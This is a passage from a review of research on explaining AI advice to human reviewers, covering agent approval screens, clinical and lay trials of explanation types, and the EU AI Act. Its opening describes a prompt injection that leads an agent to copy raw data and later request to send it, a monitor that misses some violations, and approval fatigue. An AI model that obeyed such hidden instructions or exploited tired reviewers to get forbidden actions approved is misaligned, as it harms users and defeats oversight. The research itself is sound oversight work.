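A harmless-looking action can also complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

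Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. The first had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but a statement above the buttons connected the action to the relevant earlier steps. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

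| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Linked statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The estimated further reduction in unsafe approvals from linking those facts was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The participants were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis.

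The linked statement comes from a separate monitor that tracks where each file's contents originated, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account. But the monitor can miss violations. In a test without participants, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would see no warning about the rest.

### Volume and speed

Real agents make far more than 12 requests, and few of those requests are unsafe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers behave as they did in this experiment. With short descriptions, they would approve between five and six unsafe requests, refuse 82 legitimate ones and spend about four and a half hours at the median speed. With linked statements, they would approve two or three unsafe requests, refuse 141 legitimate ones and spend more than nine hours.

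Few people would keep up that level of attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and that constant requests lead to approval fatigue, where people stop looking closely at what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners who approve repeatedly may be acting out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

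Showing people fewer prompts does not guarantee that they will examine each one more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time, although each prompt described the action in plain language. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

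Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules determined which actions each person saw, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Some approvals may also have been sincere, since a traveller may welcome insurance they never requested. But this group also blocked significantly fewer excessive actions overall, and participants had approved most of those that went through.

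Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and grouping related actions so people can review them together. They also warn of a hypothetical feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Written explanations would then become more persuasive without the actions becoming safer.

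## Trials that compare explanation types

To choose between a heatmap, similar cases and a counterfactual, a hospital or factory needs trials in which people do the same task with the same advice and only the type of explanation differs. Researchers have run several such trials. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of a written approval screen. The most informative trial for medicine tested physicians and reported their accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

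### Boxes or prototypes on chest X-rays

Between April and September 2022, 220 physicians in the United States read chest X-rays online with a simulated AI tool called ChestAId. The group included 132 radiologists, who served as the task experts, and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the 220 were residents, who are still in training.

Each physician read eight cases. For each one, they saw a short clinical note, opened the X-ray in a viewer, and then received the tool's diagnosis with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. They could accept the diagnosis, edit it, or replace it with their own. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases, chosen at random.

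The study also randomized which type of explanation each physician saw. One group saw feature-based explanations, which were boxes around the regions of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The other group saw example-based explanations, which placed a prototype, a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the tool had given, next to the patient's own.

| | Boxes | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
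| Accuracy when advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes' advantage when the advice was right is statistically significant, but the prototypes' advantage when it was wrong is not (p = 0.39). Physicians with boxes also spent significantly less time on the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

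About half of the boxes' lead comes from two of the eight cases. One was a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% accuracy with boxes, 80% with prototypes). The other was a rib fracture (64% against 46%). In the remaining six cases, accuracy with right advice was 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with prototypes. A broken rib is easy to overlook, and a box shows where it is, while a picture of another patient's broken rib does not. Boxes might have had a smaller lead in a set of cases with fewer small findings.

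On wrong advice there was no such pattern. Prototypes did better in four of the cases and boxes did better in the other four.

Neither group was much more accurate than the tool alone. The tool's advice was right in about 75.3% of all readings, so a physician who always accepted it would have scored the same. Physicians shown boxes scored 75.7%, and those shown prototypes scored 70.7%.

The researchers also calculated a measure they call simple trust, which is high when a physician quickly brings their diagnosis into line with the advice. It was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They interpret this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could increase overreliance. But the measure divides agreement by time, and people may take in a box faster than a second X-ray, which would raise the score even if they checked the advice just as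 carefully.

Physicians did not seem to notice any of this. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the tool's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two explanation types.

The benefit of boxes also depended on the reader's specialty and the tool's stated confidence. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only if the stated confidence was high (80% or more), while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly sway non-experts, and that experts are particularly sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence. However, high-confidence advice also came with tighter boxes and textbook prototypes, and low-confidence advice with looser boxes and subtler prototypes, so the physicians may have been reacting to these differences rather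 than to the confidence figure.

The design limits what the results mean for real software. Three radiologists prepared the explanations by hand, so the boxes were probably better placed than an algorithm's would be. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes improved on the diagnosis alone or prototypes made it less convincing.

### What the trade-off is worth

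Suppose the figures in the table are exactly right. Boxes gain 7.5 points when the advice is right and lose 2.5 points when it is wrong. If p is the share of advice that is right, then by the formula in the first section:

lead of boxes over prototypes = p × 7.5 − (1 − p) × 2.5

This is positive whenever p is above 25%. Hardly any hospital would use a tool that was wrong three times out of four, so boxes give higher average accuracy in any realistic setting.

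A hospital may still care more about one kind of error than the other. If a tool is right about 900 of 1,000 X-rays, boxes lead to about 67 fewer errors than prototypes among those 900 and two or three more among the other 100. Prototypes would then be the better choice only if an error after wrong advice did more than about 27 times as much harm as an error after right advice. Such a ratio is hard to defend when both errors miss the same disease, because a patient with a collapsed lung is in the same danger whether the doctor rejected a right diagnosis or accepted a wrong one.

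The figure of 27 is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on dividing by the 2.5-point difference, which is itself imprecise. If every reading is treated as independent, the data for wrong advice are compatible with anything from a 5.7-point lead for boxes to a 10.7-point lead for prototypes. Each physician read two wrong-advice cases, so the readings may not be independent and the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

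| Share of advice that is right | Lead of boxes in accuracy | Harm ratio at which prototypes win | The same ratio if prototypes lead by 10.7 points on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 3 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 5.0 points | 9 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 6.5 points | 27 | 6.3 |

At the pessimistic end of the range, an error after wrong advice would need to be only about six times as harmful, and boxes would give higher average accuracy only when more than 59% of advice was right. At the optimistic end, boxes would give higher accuracy with both right and wrong advice, so there would be no trade-off. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2.5 points would take roughly 4,700 readings with wrong advice in each group, but this experiment had about 200.

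These calculations also assume that physicians would treat advice the same way if it were right more often than in the experiment.

### When examples make advice more convincing

In the ChestAId experiment, physicians followed correct advice more often with the feature-based explanation. A trial on sore throats found the opposite. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely to decide whether patients had strep throat, a bacterial infection that calls for antibiotics. The clinicians had a list of each patient's symptoms and a smartphone photo of the throat.

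Everyone judged four patients with the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist that turns age and symptoms into a probability of strep. They then judged four others with a mock-up AI system that labelled each patient positive or negative. The researchers randomly assigned one of three kinds of supporting information:

- performance figures for the AI, such as its sensitivity, beside those of a rapid strep test
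- feature contributions, shown as bars for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue
- four example photos, two of similar throats with the same result as the AI's prediction and two with the opposite result

| | Performance figures | Feature contributions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strep patients identified | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep identified | 77% | 65% | 90% |
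| Agreement with the AI | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 45% | 51% | 40% |

The AI was right about all four patients, so agreeing with it was the same as being accurate. Participants who saw examples agreed with it significantly more often than those who saw feature contributions. The whole difference came from patients without strep, and each participant saw only two of those. The differences in testing were not significant.

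Because the AI never erred, the trial shows nothing about wrong advice. A display that made people accept everything would have scored 100%.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, although the paper's title credits explainable AI with the improvement in accuracy. With the baseline checklist, participants identified only 10% of strep patients, which is unsurprising because the checklist gave even those patients a probability of just 11–17%. The AI gave an explicit verdict instead. Participants also always used the checklist first, and on different patients. A group that saw only the AI's "positive" or "negative" verdict might have improved just as much.

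Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, included both wrong advice and a group that received advice without explanations. They recruited 274 people, about half of them psychology students, to name the species of bird in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds.

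The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's suggestion alone, with a SHAP heatmap, with the two most similar training images, or with those two images and heatmaps on all of them. The table's first two rows cover only cases where a participant's first answer and the AI's suggestion could not both be right.

| | No explanation | Heatmap | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answer changed to follow right advice | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
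| Right first answer kept despite wrong advice | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups that saw examples accepted right advice significantly more often than the heatmap group. They also kept their own right answers significantly less often than people who saw no explanation. Casolin and colleagues describe the first result as more appropriate reliance on AI and the second as less appropriate reliance on oneself. Both can be described more simply as examples making people more willing to follow the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. No type of explanation improved on unexplained advice, and adding heatmaps to the examples brought no clear benefit.

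The same people then tried to guess the AI's suggestion for four new birds from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanation matched its suggestion well, people shown examples guessed the suggestion correctly more often than people shown heatmaps, by 34 percentage points. So examples helped people work out what the AI had suggested, but not whether it was right. Two clear photographs of the wrong species can make a wrong suggestion look reasonable.

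This result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose participants resisted wrong advice much better with examples than with feature contributions. However, the examples in the two studies contained different information. Chen and colleagues labelled each example with its true answer and the model's prediction, so people could see where the model had failed. Casolin and colleagues left out these labels so that examples would carry no more information than heatmaps. Their participants could see that two birds looked alike, but not whether the AI had named them correctly.

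### Trials with many types and small groups

Other trials have tested more types at once. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 online participants accepted or rejected loan applications. On average, they reported little familiarity with loan decisions. They judged eight practice cases with feedback, then eight more without it. They worked with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice and one of four explanations: three similar applicants, SHAP contributions, three counterfactuals, or an if-then rule sufficient to produce the prediction.

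Participants who saw advice also saw the AI's confidence and its 83% accuracy in testing. The AI was right in only five of the eight cases that counted. Across all the groups with advice, participants were right an average of 69.5% of the time when the AI was right and 23.2% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 52.1%, little better than a coin toss and about 10 points lower than if they had followed every prediction.

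The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy in any comparison between groups. Stated confidence mattered more. People agreed with 83.5% of the high-confidence predictions and 60.9% of the low-confidence ones, and they were nearly as willing to follow a high-confidence prediction when it was wrong as when it was right. Some of the gap in agreement between confidence levels may come from differences between the applications, because each level appeared with only four of them.

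According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and increased reliance on right predictions. These claims rest on exploratory tests, and the statistical model behind them suggests a different result. On its log-odds scale, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 0.87, but the effect was 0.84 lower when the AI was right. If these figures have their usual meaning, the benefit arose almost entirely when the AI was wrong. That would agree with Lee and Chew, whose participants followed wrong advice less often after reading counterfactuals. It would also be more valuable than the result in the abstract, but it needs a trial designed to test it. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature contributions.

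Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types with unexplained advice. Their 286 online participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions that took common sense, such as what someone would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each of 14 questions and was wrong on five. The explanations were:

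- a sentence naming the most relevant feature
- relevance scores for every feature
- a counterfactual
- three similar stories with their answers
- a small decision tree
- a probability for each answer
- the percentage of experts who had supposedly chosen each answer

The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. After each question, participants saw the right answer and their running score.

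None of the explanation types significantly changed accuracy, the time people took, or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. People did differ in how well they thought each type explained the agent. On a 30-item questionnaire, they rated counterfactuals highest (177 points) and probabilities lowest (145), below no explanation (158). People who gave higher ratings were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

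Neither trial shows that all explanation types are equally good, because the groups in both were small. Cau and Spano had 48 people in each group, who made 144 decisions after receiving wrong advice. Silva and colleagues had about 36 in each group, who made about 180 such decisions. Even if these decisions were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups in either study. A real difference of 5 points, which would matter to a hospital, would usually go undetected.

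### Ten radiologists and almost no changed decisions

The 2026 study *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* had only ten participants, but they were radiologists doing their usual work. TNM staging records the size of a tumour and how far it has spread. For each of three lung cancer patients, the radiologists chose a stage from a whole-body scan, then saw a simulated AI recommendation, then an explanation of it. They could revise the stage after the recommendation and again after the explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for one patient, a plot of concepts the model had supposedly learned for another, and a decision tree for the third. The researchers altered one recommendation for each radiologist to provoke disagreement.

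Across 30 readings, only one radiologist changed one stage after seeing an explanation, but the explanations made the radiologists more willing to adopt the system. Six radiologists preferred the heatmap, and most ranked the concept plot last.

The study also reports that radiologists found every explanation type significantly useful, but its test was almost certain to produce that result. It compared their ratings with 1, the lowest rating on a scale from 1 to 5, so any higher rating counted in an explanation's favour. The study measured willingness to adopt rather than accuracy, so it can't show how the three types perform when advice is right or wrong. With so few revisions, even a large study of this kind might find little effect on the final stage.

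### Why two syntheses disagree

Haag (2026) synthesised experiments with 4,589 participants and found that explanations bring small gains over unexplained advice, but that the type of explanation has no significant effect. In their review of medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues instead favour example-based and concept-based methods. Concept-based methods explain an output in terms a clinician would use, such as the margin of a mass. A hospital that uses heatmaps would replace them if it followed Ud Din and colleagues, but Haag's findings would let it choose whichever type was cheapest.

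The imaging review prefers examples partly because of how it sorts the evidence. It counts counterfactuals as examples, so a success for computer-altered X-rays like those in GANterfactual would count in favour of showing real past patients, although a radiologist would have very different things to check in each case. The review also relies on a study whose participants were not medical experts. The staging radiologists liked concepts least, but a preference is weak evidence about accuracy.

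The trials that compared features with examples directly do not agree on a winner:

| Trial | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChestAId | Features ahead by 7.5 points | Examples ahead by 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Gomez and colleagues | Examples ahead by 13 points | Not tested |
| Casolin and colleagues | Examples ahead by 16 points | Features ahead by 4 points (not significant) |
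| Chen and colleagues | No difference | Examples ahead by 23 points (exploratory) |

(For Casolin and colleagues, the figures cover only cases where a first answer was wrong and the advice right, or the reverse.)

Results from earlier experiments are just as mixed. Casolin and colleagues cite a clinical study by Du and colleagues that found no significant difference in how often people accepted recommendations. They also cite an image classification study by Humer and colleagues in which only examples helped people spot wrong advice. Cau and Spano cite their own earlier work on stock trading, in which people followed confident but wrong advice more often with examples than with feature-based or rule-based explanations.

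These results are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for examples. They fit Haag's near-zero average better, but that average could mean either that explanation type makes no difference anywhere or that it makes differences in opposite directions that cancel out. The first two rows of the table favour the second possibility. With right advice, features led by 7.5 points in one trial and examples led by 13 in the other. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of 20 points between trials of this size. Explanation type therefore does seem to matter in particular tasks, even though no type is best across all of them.

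The labels "feature-based" and "example-based" are also too broad to predict the result. A box marking a broken rib and a bar for redness are both feature-based, but the box shows a physician something they might have missed, while anyone looking at the throat can already see that it is red. Among example-based explanations, a single prototype of the AI's diagnosis can only support that diagnosis, whereas Gomez and colleagues' participants could compare the patient's throat with photos of both possible answers, and Chen and colleagues' participants could see where the model had gone wrong before. The idea that results depend on what an explanation reveals is still a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing a few very different studies. A direct test would keep the explanation type fixed and vary what the explanation reveals, for instance by showing the same neighbours with and without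 their true outcomes.

Even the best type of explanation may not make people and AI perform better together than either does alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human–AI teams. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to beat that standard when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The bird and loan trials fit this pattern. In the bird trial, Casolin and colleagues' participants started out about as accurate as the AI, and every group ended up more accurate than it, including the group without explanations. In the loan trial, people who saw advice did worse than the AI alone, and no type of explanation significantly changed their accuracy.

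## How expertise and role change what an operator needs

The best explanation for a task may also depend on who reads it. Researchers have proposed two main ways to match explanations to people, either by their role around the system or by what they know and want to find out.

### Matching by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
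- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training the system.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

An operator in this scheme might only run the system and pass on its output. A nurse who also decides what to do about an alarm is both an operator and an executor.

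Creators want to improve the system, so they need explanations of its outputs and access to its internal workings. Executors want to make good decisions, so they need explanations of the outputs but rarely need access to the internals. Decision-subjects want to know why a decision went against them so they can challenge it or get a different one. These goals can conflict, for instance when a lender fears that applicants will game the system.

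Other schemes divide people differently. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, describe the builders, breakers and consumers of models in industry. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can We Do Better Explanations?*, distinguish three groups, partly by expertise: developers and AI researchers, subject-matter experts, and lay users.

Roles can be hard to assign in a hospital. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when an AI system advises on treatment. The doctor acts on the advice and is responsible for the result, but the patient decides whether to accept the treatment, and a parent or guardian may decide for a patient who can't.

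### Matching by knowledge and question

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that a role such as "model consumer" covers both doctors and patients, who know very different things. They also argue that roles look fixed, although people's needs change as they get used to a system, and that ranking everyone from novice to expert ignores much of what people know.

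Suresh and colleagues instead separate three kinds of knowledge: formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (how to use the tools) and personal (lived experience). A person can have each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the subject the data describe, and the surroundings in which people use the system. A ward nurse may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but more personal knowledge of the patient than any other staff member. Suresh and colleagues describe needs separately, as long-term goals, the objectives that serve those goals, and immediate tasks.

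*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) starts from the questions users ask. Its question bank covers a system's data, output, performance and overall logic. It also covers questions about a single case, such as why the system gave this output, why it did not give another, and what would have to change to get a different one. Each question suggests a type of explanation, such as feature contributions for "why" and counterfactuals for "what would have to change".

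The two approaches lead to different displays for the ward alarm:

| | Matching by role | Matching by knowledge and question |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | An executor, so feature contributions or a short text | Has watched the patient all shift and asks whether the readings can be right. A counterfactual margin, with the time of each reading |
| Intensive care specialist | An executor, so the same as the nurse | Knows the physiology and asks what else could cause this pattern. Similar patients, with their treatment and outcome |
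| Engineer | A creator, so explanations of outputs plus the internals | Knows the model but not the ward, and asks why one ward gets so many false alarms. A global ranking and the most influential training cases |
| Patient | A decision-subject, so what would have changed the decision | Knows their own symptoms and asks what is wrong and what happens next. A plain written explanation |

The engineer gets much the same explanation whether it is chosen by role or by question. The nurse and the specialist share one display under the role scheme but get separate ones under the question scheme. The patient's case is the clearest argument for starting from questions. A counterfactual suits a loan applicant who can pay off a debt, but not a patient, who can't decide to have less lactate.

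Starting from users' questions takes more work, because the developer has to find out what people ask, and the same nurse may ask something else an hour later. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews research by Naiseh and colleagues, who warn that one interface could hardly cover all the questions users might have.

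Neither paper provides evidence that its approach improves decisions. Tomsett and colleagues illustrate their approach with six scenarios. Suresh and colleagues used theirs to classify 58 papers. This shows that the vocabulary fits the literature, but not that a nurse with the matched display would handle more alarms correctly.

### Whether experts benefit more

An expert can check advice against evidence of their own, so one might expect experts to gain the most from explanations. A simple calculation shows why this is only partly right. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the operator and the system make mistakes independently. Let p be the share of advice that is right and u the operator's accuracy alone. When the two disagree, the chance that the system is right is:

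p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)u]

| Chance the system is right in a disagreement | Novice, 60% accurate alone | Expert, 85% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right 80% of the time | 73% | 41% |
| Advice right 90% of the time | 86% | 61% |

The novice should follow either system. Doing so raises their accuracy by 20 points with the weaker system and 30 with the stronger one, but they catch none of the mistakes the system makes. The expert should ignore the weaker system, and gains only 5 points by always following the stronger one. Novices therefore gain more than experts from correct advice, but are also more exposed to wrong advice.

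An explanation can do more to help an expert than a novice catch the system's mistakes. With the stronger system, the expert should reject the advice if the explanation reveals something at least 1.6 times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. The novice would need evidence six times as likely, and would have to be able to recognise it. But the calculation overstates the expert's advantage, because a faint lesion can fool both the radiologist and the model, and then no disagreement prompts a second look.

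Gaube and colleagues (2023) tested part of this in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave correct advice to 106 radiologists, who were the task experts, and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Some of the X-rays had an annotation explaining the advice. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the annotations made the non-radiologists significantly more accurate (p = 0.042) but not the radiologists (p = 0.12). The annotations had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence.

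These p-values are weak evidence that the two groups differ. If the radiologists also improved somewhat, and the two estimates were about equally precise, the difference between the effects would be only about a third of its standard error. In the ChestAId trial, the benefit of boxes over prototypes also depended on specialty, as well as on the tool's stated confidence. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice, so their experiment covers non-experts' potential gains but not their potential losses.

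There is less evidence on losses. In Lee and Chew's experiment, wrong advice reduced laypeople's accuracy more than therapists'. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of eye scans for complications of cancer drugs. When the case was complex and the AI was wrong, explanations appropriately lowered the experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. But the study measured trust in an interview, so it doesn't show how either group would have treated the patient.

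Some explanations may help specialists more. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which 16 readers saw similar cases. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited especially. Gaube and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and the type of explanation could account for the difference. Non-experts can use an annotation to see where to look, but a similar case helps only readers who can tell which similarities matter. This would fit both results, but no experiment has varied both expertise and explanation type while including enough wrong advice to confirm it.

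Expertise also matters less when the check is easy. In Senoner and colleagues' circuit board task, laypeople gained nearly as much from heatmaps as factory workers did.

Experience does not reliably protect operators from wrong AI advice either. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study of mammogram readers in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis at every level of experience, though not necessarily equally strongly. Experts may also not read the explanation. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about prescribing advice in cancer care. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant to the patient, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners who often used decision support, explanations made participants more inclined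 to accept recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found that optometrists made better referral decisions with explained AI advice than on their own, but worse decisions than the AI alone. If accuracy were all that mattered, the best explanation for operators who are less accurate than the system would be one that persuaded them to override its advice less often. But they would then no longer serve as a check on the system.

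### Individual traits

Operators in the same job also differ. The trait researchers have studied most in this context is need for cognition, the tendency to think hard and enjoy it. An operator with a high need for cognition might read a detailed explanation that a colleague would skip, so a developer could in theory give the two different displays.

The results don't support this yet. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, and found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from them. But Cau and Spano, who also measured the trait in their loan trial, found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in it. Even if the effect in *To Trust or to Think* proved dependable, it would show who benefits from being made to think, not who needs examples and who needs feature contributions.

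Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. The ratings varied with people's decision-making style, how much mental effort the explanation took, and the kind of decision. Participants imagined decisions about themselves, so the study is more informative about affected people than about operators. It also points to a practical difficulty, because mental effort depends on the situation. A nurse with time for detail at the start of a shift may have none by the end.

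In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked a small group of clinicians in emergency medicine and infectious diseases to rate three types of explanation for predictions about who needs a hospital bed: one showing how much each input contributed, a decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on one another). No two clinicians reached even moderate agreement on any of the three. Ratings of the Bayesian network differed significantly by specialty and by years of experience.

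Differences between broad groups may be more usable than individual traits. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested a method called Occlusion-1 on 99 people recruited online and 69 medical students. The method shows how much the output changes when the software removes one input. The online group rated their understanding at 6.55 on average with text explanations and 5.49 with charts. The medical students' ratings were almost the same for both (6.73 and 6.81). A hospital could therefore give patients text and leave the choice of format open for staff. But these are self-ratings, and people can misjudge how well they understand something.

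### Why operators' preferences are a poor guide

Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians Wysocki and colleagues interviewed often overestimated how well they understood the AI's outputs, and that their actual understanding varied across the six types of output they saw. Ud Din and colleagues describe all 27 clinicians as ophthalmologists, but the group was made up of ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. The study can show that self-ratings are unreliable, but these groups are too small to show which profession misjudges its understanding most.

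Other studies also suggest that feeling informed differs from deciding well. In Gomez and colleagues' sore throat trial, clinicians rated the familiar checklist highest for understanding (5.20), although they had missed most strep patients with it. They rated the AI with example photos significantly lower (4.82), but agreed with its correct advice most often when they saw those photos.

Doctors may also prefer an explanation for the wrong reason. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, most doctors favoured the heatmaps that matched what they expected the model to react to, and some said they liked these heatmaps because the lesion was outlined more accurately. But if the model had relied on something other than the polyp, the most faithful heatmap would have looked wrong to the doctors, even though it would have been the most useful warning.

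Stated preferences also differ between studies. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians said that feature contributions increased their understanding slightly more than counterfactuals or rules did. The 41 practitioners in Naiseh and colleagues' study found counterfactuals and examples the easiest to understand. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want. Heatmaps and feature contributions for individual cases were among the most common requests, although heatmaps have a poor record in diagnosis.

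The gap is widest for safety. Among the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that explicitly measured each outcome, 25 of 33 reported that explanations improved understanding, and 20 of 22 reported that clinicians found them useful. Only two of six reported that explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately let it get some cases wrong.

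Asking operators which type of explanation they like best therefore mostly reveals what they will tolerate, which has some value because people skip displays they find tedious. It is more useful to ask what they would check before acting on an alarm, and what they can see or measure in the time they have. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues include a study of rural clinics in China where doctors often lacked the equipment or medicines that the AI recommended, a problem that no explanation of the recommendation would have fixed.

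### How EU law divides the roles

The European Union's AI Act sorts people by role. Three of its articles concern explanations, each for a different party:

- Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, meaning the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it.
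- Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most uses on the Act's list of high-risk applications, and only decisions that significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of the three prescribes a type of explanation. A hospital could comply by providing a heatmap, similar cases or a counterfactual, as long as staff can interpret the output. Article 14 resembles Suresh and colleagues' framework more than a list of roles, because it sets out tasks the overseer must be able to perform. A hospital could test whether a nurse can interpret and override an alarm.

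Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

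Affected people already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

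The ruling gives an operator much less. It concerns automated decisions, so it may not cover a case where a nurse weighs an alarm and then decides. The patient then depends on the nurse or doctor to explain what happened. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the algorithm may pass on its conclusion, and the patient could not tell that nobody had assessed it independently.

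## Control rooms, cockpits and ships' bridges

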